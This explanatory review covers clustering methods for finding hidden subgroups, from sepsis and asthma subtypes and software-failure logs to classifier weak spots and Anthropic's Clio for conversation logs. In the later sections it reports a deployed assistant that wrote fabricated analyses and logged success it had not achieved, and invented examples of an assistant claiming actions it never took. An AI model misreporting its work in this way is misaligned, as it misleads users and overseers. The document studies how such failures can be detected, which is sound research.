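| 3 with 1, or 3 with 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 with 4, 5 or 6 | 0.17 |
| 1 or 2 with 4, 5 or 6 | 0.00 |

Failure 3 fits best with failures 1 and 2, but the link is weak, which a single run of k-means would not have shown. To form the final groups, Monti and colleagues treat 1 − C as a distance and use hierarchical clustering, which starts with every item alone and repeatedly merges the closest groups. In the example, this would give {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The average consensus is 0.67 within the first group and 1 within the second, so an analyst has more reason to trust the second.

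Yoon and colleagues repeated the SENECA procedure on 20 subsets, each with 80% of the patients. Any two patients should appear together in about 13 of the 20 subsets. The 20,189 cases form about 204 million pairs to track.

Seymour and colleagues compared different numbers of groups and chose four. They considered group size, how cleanly the consensus values separated, and whether pairs within a group had values above 0.8. Using five or six groups gave little statistical improvement.

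### The four sepsis subtypes

They named the groups alpha, beta, gamma and delta. The laboratory values below are medians from the derivation cohort, the patients in whom the researchers first found the groups.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 33% | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| Mean age | 60 | 71 | 65 | 63 |
| Creatinine (kidney), mg/dL | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
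| Erythrocyte sedimentation rate (inflammation), mm/h | 28 | 61 | 92 | 31 |
| Aspartate transaminase (liver), U/L | 28 | 23 | 30 | 118 |
| Lactate (poor circulation), mmol/L | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Mean SOFA score | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Died in hospital | 2% | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| Died within 28 days | 5% | 13% | 24% | 40% |

Alpha patients had the fewest abnormal results. Beta patients were older and had kidney problems, gamma patients had more inflammation and lung problems, and delta patients had liver damage and shock. The mix varied between the 12 hospitals, with gamma making up 23% of cases at one and 50% at another.

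Later reviews give different death rates for the same groups. For delta, *The Omics Complexity in Sepsis* gives 40% and *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning* gives 32%. Both figures come from the derivation cohort, but the 40% is for deaths within 28 days among the 16,552 individuals, and the 32% is for deaths in hospital among all 20,189 cases.

The rates also changed in a second cohort of 31,160 people treated at the same hospitals in 2013 and 2014. Seymour and colleagues clustered these patients again from scratch and found groups with similar profiles, but 28-day mortality was 9% for alpha, 11% for beta, 9% for gamma and 29% for delta. Gamma's death rate had been nearly five times alpha's in the first cohort and was now the same. Only delta clearly stood out in both cohorts. Yoon and colleagues later applied the procedure in three European cities and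 could not closely reproduce the four groups.

### What the subtypes add to a severity score

Doctors already have scores that rank patients by risk, so a subtype should add information that those scores lack. The sepsis subtypes beta and gamma had similar SOFA scores, but beta patients mainly had kidney problems and gamma patients mainly had inflammation. Doctors could not distinguish the two groups from the sepsis diagnosis or the total score.

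The subtypes' benefit for predicting death is less clear. Seymour and colleagues divided trial patients into four equal groups by APACHE III, another severity score, and found a range of death rates similar to the range across the subtypes. The differences in mortality between subtypes are also less surprising because the researchers chose their variables partly for known links with outcomes.

Measurements that the clustering did not use are better evidence. Seymour and colleagues compared 27 blood markers of the body's response to infection across the groups, and 23 differed in at least one of four studies. The median level of interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal, was 3 to 8 times as high in delta as in alpha. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

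Seymour and colleagues also simulated how the mix of subtypes could change a trial's result. The ProCESS trial had tested early goal-directed therapy, an intensive protocol for treating septic shock, and found no benefit. They resampled its patients 10,000 times for each of several mixes. When most patients were alpha, 35% of the simulated trials showed a benefit, and when half were delta, more than 60% showed harm. Changing the mix of APACHE III scores had a smaller effect, which suggests that the subtypes contain information about treatment that the score lacks. However, every simulation reused the same 1,341 patients, so any chance difference between the groups would reappear in all of them. In two other trials, standard tests found no significant difference in treatment effect between the subtypes.

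### Latent class analysis

K-means puts every patient in exactly one group, even a patient halfway between two centres. Latent class analysis instead assumes that the population is a mixture of K hidden classes, each with its own typical pattern of values. The probability of a patient's values y₁, …, y_J is

p(y) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ fₖⱼ(yⱼ),

where πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and fₖⱼ(yⱼ) is the probability, or the probability density, of value yⱼ for variable j in that class. The software looks for the shares and distributions that make the observed data most likely. Bayes' rule then gives the patient's probability of belonging to class k:

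P(k | y) = πₖ Πⱼ fₖⱼ(yⱼ) / p(y).

Suppose class A contains 60% of patients and class B contains 40%. High lactate occurs in 10% of A and 50% of B, and low blood pressure in 20% of A and 60% of B. For a patient with both, multiplying each class's share by its rates for the two findings gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012 for A and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, so the probability of B is 0.12/0.132, or 91%. For a patient with low blood pressure but normal lactate, the products are 0.108 and 0.12, and the probability of B is only 53%. A hard assignment would put both patients in B without recording that the second assignment is much less certain.

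The formula multiplies the variables together, so it assumes that they are independent within each class. Sinha, Calfee and Delucchi (2021) warn in *Practitioner's Guide to Latent Class Analysis* that violating this assumption can produce spurious classes. If the analyst in the example enters low blood pressure twice, as systolic and diastolic readings that always agree, the second patient's probability of B rises from 53% to 77%, even though the second reading adds no information. Sinha and colleagues advise looking closely at any pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5. Logs would need the same check, because an agent that makes many tool calls will usually also have a long trace and a high cost.

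Latent class analysis can be more accurate than k-means when its assumptions hold. Sinha and colleagues cite a simulation in which k-means misclassified about four times as many cases, even though the data had been designed to suit k-means. But latent class analysis needs more computing power, which limits the number of variables it can handle.

When Seymour and colleagues applied latent class analysis to the SENECA data, four classes again fitted well and had similar clinical profiles, so the groups are probably not just a product of k-means. This comparison can't reveal problems with the patients or variables, because both analyses used the same ones.

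Latent class analysis can also divide a single scale of severity into classes. Sinha and colleagues call this the "Salsa effect", after mild, medium and hot sauce. When it happens, the classes keep the same order on almost every variable, so their profiles form roughly parallel lines on a graph. The SENECA profiles cross, because beta has the worst creatinine, gamma the highest sedimentation rate and delta the worst liver results. Severity still explains part of the pattern, since alpha is mild and delta is severe on most measures.

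### Guiding a model towards a known subtype

Doctors sometimes suspect a subtype exists but can't define it precisely. T2-high asthma, for example, involves type 2 inflammation, an immune reaction common in allergy. Patients with it tend to respond better to inhaled steroids, so identifying them helps guide treatment. Signs include a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, but no definition is widely accepted and many patients never have the relevant tests.

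*Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning* looked for this subtype in 44,642 adults with asthma in Philadelphia. The researchers fitted a Bayesian latent class model with two classes. In a Bayesian model, the analyst states beforehand which values of the unknown quantities are plausible, and the data then revise these beliefs, called priors. The likelihood for one patient was

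L = Σ_d P(d | x) Πⱼ p(rⱼ | d, x) p(yⱼ | d)^rⱼ Πₖ p(wₖ | d),

where d is the class, 0 or 1, and x holds background facts such as age and smoking. The yⱼ are numerical values such as the eosinophil count, and the wₖ are yes-or-no items such as a prescription. If value j exists, rⱼ is 1. If it is missing, rⱼ is 0 and the term for the value becomes 1, while p(rⱼ | d, x) still counts the absence as evidence, much as in the model of Mikalsen and colleagues.

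The researchers set informative priors for three features: the eosinophil count, a positive allergy skin test and a diagnosis code for allergy. For eosinophils, they started from a clinical threshold of 150 cells per microlitre, which 53% of the patients with a count reached. They assumed that the T2-high class included 80% of those patients and 30% of the patients below the threshold. These guesses imply that 75% of the class would reach the threshold and 76% of the other patients would not, and the researchers centred the prior on those rates. For allergy codes, they required at least 52% of the T2-high class and at most 17% of the other class to have one, regardless of the data.

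The model put 38.7% of patients in the T2-high class. Most patients' probabilities of belonging to the class were close to 0 or 1, and 16,218 patients (36.3%) had a probability of at least 0.5. These patients averaged 4.1 asthma visits a year, compared with 1.8 for the rest. 86% of them had a prescription for a combination inhaler, compared with 42% of the rest. The researchers interpreted the class as "uncontrolled T2-high" asthma.

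The evidence for inflammation is weaker than the name suggests. Average eosinophil counts were 220 in the class and 180 outside it, both above the clinical threshold. The groups differed much more clearly in their contact with doctors. Only 3,653 patients had a test for immunoglobulin E, an antibody involved in allergy, and 3,527 of them, or 97%, were in the class. Half of the model's 12 features measured visits, flare-ups or prescriptions. The researchers also collected allergy codes only from visits for asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so patients with more of these visits had more chances to receive a code.

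For comparison, the researchers applied a simple rule that classified a patient as T2-high if any of the three guided features was positive. The rule labelled 62% of patients positive and could not classify 15%. The model placed fewer than half of the rule-positive patients in the T2-high class. It gave a probability to every patient the rule could not classify, but placed 89.5% of them outside the class. For patients with few tests, this result may reflect gaps in their records more than their asthma.

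The researchers call the method fully unsupervised because they gave no patient a label. But they chose two classes and used priors to specify what one of them should look like, so finding a class with allergy codes and raised eosinophils is not a discovery of T2-high asthma. The link between that class and heavy use of care is closer to a discovery, since the priors on those features were weak. It is still a hypothesis for further study, and the researchers recommend using the method to generate such hypotheses. They could test the effect of the priors by running the model again with weak ones throughout. If the same class appeared, the data alone would support it. An engineer could use the same approach to look for more cases of a suspected failure mode, but it would be a poor way to find one that nobody suspects.

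### Choices made before any group appeared

Both studies depended on decisions that no algorithm made.

| Choice | Sepsis | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a case | Suspected infection and 2 SOFA points | Asthma code, reliever inhaler, records spanning at least a year |
| Values used | Most abnormal in six hours | Averages, latest results, yearly rates and yes-or-no items |
| Transformation | Logarithms for skewed variables, then rescaling | The same |
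| Missing values | Imputed | Modelled as evidence |
| Number of groups | Four, after comparing alternatives | Two, fixed in advance |

The choice of variables affects which groups k-means finds. After rescaling, k-means gives each variable equal weight, so an organ with several tests counts several times. SENECA included bilirubin and two liver enzymes that often rise together, which made it easier for a group with liver damage to appear. Sinha and colleagues advise leaving outcomes such as death out of the variables, so that differences in outcome are not built into the groups. They also advise fixing the number of classes before looking at outcomes, so that nobody can pick the number that gives the most impressive difference.

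Seymour and colleagues tested whether the groups depended on several of their choices. They dropped the variables that were often missing, also tried dropping highly correlated ones, including one of the liver enzymes, and separately extended the time window from six to twelve hours. The groups changed little each time. But all of these tests started from the same 29 variables, and the researchers acknowledge that adding other information, such as gene activity or the type of microbe, could move patients to different groups.

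## Finding hidden groups in software failures and classifier errors

Engineers were grouping machine failures without labels before they could use language models to read logs. Some clustered the logs of ordinary software to find recurring failure modes. Others searched the mistakes of image classifiers for kinds of images that the classifiers handled unusually badly. Researchers have since moved on from both sets of methods, but they tested these methods against reference answers, which most collections of AI logs lack.

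### Clustering software logs by counting events

Rosenberg and Moonen (2018), in *Improving Problem Identification via Automated Log Clustering using Dimensionality Reduction*, studied 1,436 failing runs from 18 integration tests at Cisco Systems Norway. They adapted LogCluster, an earlier method for online services. It replaces details that change from run to run, such as timestamps, with a fixed token, so that lines reporting the same kind of event become identical. Each log then becomes a list of counts, one for each type of event, and each event e gets a weight:

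w(e) = 0.5 c(e) + 0.5 S(log(N/nₑ)).

Here c(e) is 1 if the event occurs only in failing runs and 0 otherwise, N is the number of logs to cluster, nₑ is the number of those logs that contain the event, and S maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Among 100 failing logs, an error message that appears in 10 of them and in no successful run gets a weight of 0.95 (using natural logarithms). A start-up message that appears in every log gets 0.25. Hierarchical clustering then groups the logs, and an engineer reads one representative log from each cluster.

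Rosenberg and Moonen found that this worked on the Cisco logs, and that first compressing the counts into fewer dimensions made the results more accurate and less sensitive to the settings. The logs came from tests run during real development work, not from customers' use. The reference labels came from text patterns that Cisco's engineers had written to recognise known issues, and every failing run in the dataset matched exactly one issue. The study could therefore measure only how well clustering recovers problems that engineers already recognise, so it provides little evidence about finding new ones.

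### Injecting faults into a cloud platform

In *Enhancing the Analysis of Software Failures in Cloud Computing Systems*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2021) deliberately caused failures in OpenStack, a platform of about 20 million lines of code that manages virtual machines, storage and networks. They injected one artificial fault, such as a wrong return value or a long delay, in each of 2,538 experiments, and OpenStack failed in 1,314 of them.

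They described each run by how often each of 40 to 64 message types passed between the system's components. These counts vary even between healthy runs because message timing is unpredictable. Manually giving more informative messages higher weights had taken about two weeks, so they used deep embedded clustering to learn a suitable representation instead.

The method first trains an autoencoder on the counts. It then discards the half of the network that reconstructs them and clusters the compressed runs with k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which every centre is an actual run. It calculates each run's probability of belonging to each cluster from the run's distances to these centres. It then squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. Further training adjusts the network and the centres to bring the probabilities closer to these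 sharper values, and the cycle repeats until fewer than 0.1% of runs change cluster. This training creates part of the separation between the final clusters, as it does in the clinical network of Ren and colleagues.

Fault injection gave Cotroneo and colleagues a basis for reference labels, which deployed logs lack. They knew what every run should have done because they chose the workload. Their scripts checked whether the virtual machines and other resources worked, and they restored the system to a clean state before each run so earlier faults could not affect later runs. In a deployed system, engineers may not know what a user intended, several faults can overlap, and some failures go unnoticed.

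The researchers labelled each run by its effect, such as a failed virtual machine or an unreachable network, rather than by the injected fault. One type of fault can have different effects in different places, and 48% of the injections caused no failure. They assigned the labels using the automatic checks, error messages, system logs and anomalies in the traces, and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The clustering also used the traces, so the labels were not completely independent of it.

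They measured accuracy by purity, the share of runs whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. The last row of this table gives the purity of a single cluster containing every run, calculated from the class sizes.

| Method | New infrastructure | Network tasks | Storage tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep embedded clustering | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| K-medoids with hand-set weights | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
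| K-medoids without weights | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One cluster for everything | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Deep embedded clustering did best on these raw counts. When the researchers first filtered out variation that also occurs in fault-free runs, k-medoids with weights set by hand from expert knowledge of the system did better, scoring 0.94, 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.84, 0.83 and 0.89 for deep embedded clustering.

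Purity also drops little when a method misses a rare type of failure. Cotroneo and colleagues compared the sizes of the clusters with those of the true classes and found that no method had reported any SSH failures, in which a virtual machine runs but nobody can connect to it. The messages were too similar to those of a failed virtual machine. In the new-infrastructure workload, SSH failures made up 41 of 1,076 runs, so missing all of them would lower purity by less than 0.04.

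Counts work well for software whose components exchange a few dozen fixed types of message. They reveal much less about an AI agent, which may write one file whether the report it saves is correct or wrong. Newer work on agents therefore embeds the text of the steps, as Dar does, or groups failures by cause, as Huang and colleagues do.

### When good overall accuracy hides a weak subgroup

A classifier can score well on a class and still fail on part of it that nobody has labelled separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this hidden stratification. In its main example, a classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the cases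 it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half of the images without the condition, the classifier missed 1% of cases with a drain and 15% of those without. It probably relied on the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The classifier performed worse on untreated cases, where detection could have been most useful because the condition can be fatal without treatment.

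Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether clustering could have found this group without the radiologist. They ran k-means on the classifier's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, which would have been a strong clue. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The classifier was poor at detecting degenerative joint disease, but the disease appeared in 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error cluster, a difference too small to notice.

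Once someone has named a subgroup, training a classifier with labels for it may remove the gap in performance. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial classifier trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 X-ray studies, it detected pneumothorax about as well in patients without drains as it did overall. Its performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup tested that had no label in training. Pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down, so the missing label may not fully explain the drop.

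### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of inputs that share a recognisable trait and on which a classifier does badly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that clusters the images within each class by the classifier's internal features. If two subgroups of a class had identical features, the classifier would perform equally well on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that their features differ at least somewhat, so clustering may be able to separate them.

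On real images of skin lesions, GEORGE found a subgroup that was not marked in the training labels. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of trials, GEORGE also split the remaining benign images, producing one cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 for lesions that had needed a biopsy.

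Other clusters were much more mixed. In a set of celebrity photographs, one cluster contained about 88% of the blond men, a group the classifier often got wrong, but only about 14% of its members were blond men, so a person looking through it would probably not have seen what was wrong. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a related problem: training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how an image was taken. Sohoni and colleagues' argument guarantees some difference in the features, but that difference may be too small for clustering to detect.

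*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-step method that adds the classifier's errors to the clustering and describes each group in words.

Domino embeds the inputs. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP gives similar embeddings to a picture and a phrase that describes it.

**Fit a mixture.** As in latent class analysis, the model is a mixture of hidden groups, here each with a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The software looks for the groups that maximise

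Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where Sⱼ is group j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and prediction for item i. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Suppose 90% of the images in each of two groups show pneumothorax, but the classifier predicts "healthy" for 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. For a missed pneumothorax, the label favours neither group, and the prediction favours the first by 8 to 1. With γ at 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, this becomes about a billion to one. Without such a large exponent, the many numbers in an embedding could drown out the prediction, but too large a value produces groups with the same type of error and nothing else in common. Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those in which labels and predictions differ most.

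To describe each group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the group. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches that difference.

### How often the methods recover planted subgroups

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted weaknesses in 1,235 classifiers of photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They altered training sets of real data by making a subgroup rare, mislabeling some of its members, or making a class correlate with another feature, as pneumothorax does with chest drains. They kept a classifier only if it did clearly worse on the targeted subgroup.

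Domino found 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of cases. Some of the misses may be counted unfairly, because a trained classifier can have weaknesses that nobody planted. A baseline that only sorted items by true label and prediction, without using embeddings, did better than Domino on photographs where a class coincided with another feature. If a classifier relies on drains, the missed cases will mostly be patients without drains, so looking at the missed cases may be enough.

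Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on a public benchmark from the Domino project in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Their own method, MCSD, looks for items that have high errors and are close neighbours in the embedding space. The table gives the average percentage of a discovered group's ten highest-ranked items that belonged to the planted group.

| Method | Coinciding feature | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
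|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47 | 61 | 61 |
| Domino | 36 | 53 | 52 |
| Spotlight | 32 | 29 | 43 |
| PlaneSpot | 26 | 18 | 29 |

Even with the best method, about four to five of the top ten items did not belong to the planted subgroup, and that method's developers made the comparison. Yu and colleagues also criticise the benchmark because its planted subgroups come from attributes that someone had already recorded. As in the Cisco study, a method therefore gets no credit for finding an unrecorded weakness.

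These methods use errors to choose the groups, so a high error rate in the same data is weak evidence that a group is real. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) calls for researchers to separate proposing groups from validating them. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this by finding groups in one dataset and scoring them in another.

### What replaced these methods, and what they all require

Groups found in embeddings often have no clear common theme. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), more recent methods use people or vision-language models to tag each item with attributes, then group the items by tag. These groups are easier to understand, but a weakness that none of the tags describes can still go unnoticed.

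Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, raise a different objection to methods like Domino, which take their descriptions from a separate model. A phrase may therefore fit the images without explaining the classifier's mistakes. CB-SLICE works with classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and base their final answer on those. It changes one concept at a time to find which ones affect the answer, then clusters the errors by the concepts that matter most. This ties the explanation to the classifier, but only for classifiers built this way and only for the concepts they are set up to predict.

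All of these methods need a measure of how wrong the classifier was on each item, which normally requires the correct answer. GEORGE clusters items within each true class, Domino uses the true label in its formula, and CB-SLICE starts from items that the classifier got wrong. MCSD needs only an error score, so a pass or fail result might be enough for an agent on a benchmark.

An open conversation seldom has a single correct answer to check the reply against. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a difficult letter to a landlord, many different replies could be good, and the log usually doesn't record whether the one they received was. Researchers can plant known topics in synthetic conversations, as Anthropic did to test Clio, its system for clustering conversations, but the topic doesn't show whether the reply was wrong.

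## Clustering whole conversations from deployed systems

The log of a deployed chatbot typically contains the user's messages, the replies and any tool calls, but no record of whether the system succeeded. When a conversation stops, the user may have left satisfied, given up or believed a wrong answer. Some products let people rate replies, but few people do, and those who do are probably not typical, so ratings are a case of informative observation.

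An analyst could cluster only the runs that show some sign of failure, such as an error code or a complaint, or cluster all the runs and look for failures among the groups.

### Failures that no indicator reports

Evidence from one deployed agent shows how much the narrower approach can miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026, performing about 40 scheduled jobs and sending the results to its owner through messaging apps. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automated indicator looked healthy.

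These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70% of them by noticing something odd in the output, such as a shallow digest or a missing report. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught immediately would not have counted as silent. In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty output, which was recorded as normal.

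In four incidents, the system turned an error or stray context into believable false text. One began when a logging mistake put error messages where notes for a later step should have been. The language model then wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No such crisis had happened, but the system delivered the analysis as a routine digest. In another incident, a weekly review job recorded in its status file that the language model had worked, whether or not it had.

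A method that clusters only runs already marked as failed would have excluded all of these incidents while they were silent. Including every run would have made most, but not all, of them available for analysis. One new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, so it left no log.

Wu also asked whether the system's own audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It could not have fully caught any of them, and in 12 cases it had no relevant check. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. In this system, a fixed list of checks was therefore nearly useless against new failures, though useful against known ones.

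The study covers one system with one human operator, who classified the incidents with the help of an AI assistant and without independent reviewers. Wu notes that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The data exclude failures that were still silent in June, so the longest silences may exceed 60 days.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, clusters conversations without first selecting failures. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it as a way to find uses and risks of Claude models that nobody had thought to look for.

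Clio starts by extracting facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or the user's request. Ordinary code can count the turns. For the request, a small language model processes the conversation and answers the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. An embedding model converts each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means uses these to group the answers, so anything an answer omits can't affect the groups.

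The number of clusters depends on the sample size and can reach many thousands. Anthropic does not publish the exact numbers, because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice. Tamkin and colleagues say that k-means works well for finding neighbourhoods in a "continuous manifold of conversation types". They do not claim that the clusters have natural boundaries, which makes a Clio cluster a weaker category than a medical subtype.

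A larger language model then names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that it can identify what distinguishes the cluster.

Because nobody can read thousands of descriptions, Clio also builds a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster descriptions and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40. A language model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best category and renames the categories to fit their contents. The process repeats until few enough categories remain at the top. With L levels, the target number of clusters changes at each step by a factor of

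(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)).

For example, three levels with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top give a factor of 0.1, so the middle level has about 100. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a marketing video caption goes into a cluster about social media captions, then into broader clusters about social media content and digital marketing.

Two further steps protect privacy. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a language model then removes any remaining cluster descriptions that contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, later extracted private details from the summaries that a local copy of Clio produced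 from synthetic medical chats.

Minimum cluster sizes also hide rare failures. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off both the size limits and the audit, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it finds patterns across many conversations.

### What the synthetic test measured

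To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each and write conversations about them. This produced 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of the transcripts in the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio summarised the transcripts and formed small clusters without help, but the researchers then gave it the 20 true categories and had it assign each small cluster to one of them. The score therefore measures whether the small clusters kept the topics apart, not whether Clio could discover the categories. On 19,488 synthetic transcripts about harmful subjects, with 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers also ran Clio without supplying categories and judged the results by eye. Most groups were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category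 that also covered troubleshooting technology.

Good recovery of planted topics is weak evidence that Clio would find an unknown failure, for several reasons:

- Clio asks about the user's request, so its summaries preserve the topic. A mistake in the reply might never reach the summary.
- The planted topics were large, with about 970 transcripts each on average. A new failure might appear in ten.
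- The planted topics had clear definitions, and Claude wrote each transcript to fit one. Real conversations wander. In a manual review of 200 real ones, the summaries were accurate 96% of the time, and the main problem was that they left out some of the requests in long conversations about several topics.

For a more relevant test, researchers could take conversations on hundreds of topics, insert the same mistake into 1% of the replies, and check whether any cluster description mentions it.

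### What Clio found in real traffic

Anthropic has used Clio to find patterns in real traffic that were hard to see in single conversations. In one cluster, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt. Clio also revealed traffic from accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

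Tamkin and colleagues also used it to find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the separate models that flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was on a scale from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where the measures disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, some security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of requests for unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

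This resembles searching for subgroups on which image classifiers perform poorly, except that Claude's rating replaces the correct answer. The substitution is reasonable because Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers on 200 conversations. But this method can't expose a blind spot that Claude and the classifiers share, because they would agree.

All of these discoveries concern what users did or what the safety classifiers missed. Tamkin and colleagues do not report a cluster of conversations in which Claude's replies failed in an unexpected way. After Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio to look for unforeseen risks. The company says the results helped it refine its safety measures and act against abusive accounts.

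### Why one failure scatters across many topics

Topic clustering works against failure discovery because the same mistake can happen in conversations about anything. These four log summaries are invented:

| Log | What the user wanted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of an apartment lease | The reply described a clause that the lease did not contain |
| 2 | An email to a landlord about a lease | The assistant said it had sent the email but had no way to send one |
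| 3 | An explanation of blood test results | The reply described a result that the report did not contain |
| 4 | A message to a clinic about a blood test | The assistant said it had sent the message but had no way to send one |

Most of the words in each summary are about leases or blood tests, so an ordinary embedding would probably group summary 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. An engineer would want 1 with 3, because in both the assistant invented part of a document, and 2 with 4, because in both it claimed an action that never took place. The two groupings share no pairs, so T = 0 in the earlier notation. With A = 2, B = 2 and M = 6, the adjusted Rand index is (0 − 0.67)/(2 − 0.67) = −0.5, which is worse than chance. If the summaries covered only the user's request, as Clio's often do, the data would not include the failures at all.

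Collecting more data does not solve this. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations contain the same false claim of having sent a message, and these 1,000 cases are spread evenly over 1,000 topic clusters. Each cluster of 100 conversations then has only one case. A language model that reads 50 random summaries to name a cluster has a 50% chance of seeing that case, and its instructions are to name what most of the summaries share, so no cluster's name would mention the failure.

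How conversations are grouped can depend on what the model is asked about each one. Tamkin and colleagues point out that asking about a user's prompting style would group different conversations together than asking about the topic. An analyst could instead ask what went wrong in each conversation, which leads to methods that cluster explanations of failures.

Such questions need careful testing. Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, on roughly 250,000 conversations each. A poorly worded question could produce categories that misrepresented the conversations, and these errors were hard to catch because the researchers weren't allowed to read the originals. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading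 categories on Claude traffic, which has less casual and creative use.

### Describing a text by thousands of features

Another option is to replace the single embedding with a long list of features that people can understand, and then select those that matter. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and feed its internal activations to a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learns 65,536 features, most of which are inactive for any given input, as in the network that Lasko and colleagues trained on uric acid curves. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Another language model labels each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not.

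For every text, Jiang and colleagues keep each feature's highest activation, as Lasko and colleagues did for each patient. To cluster texts, they record only whether each feature is present and measure the overlap between two texts by their Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = (number of features in both) / (number of features in either).

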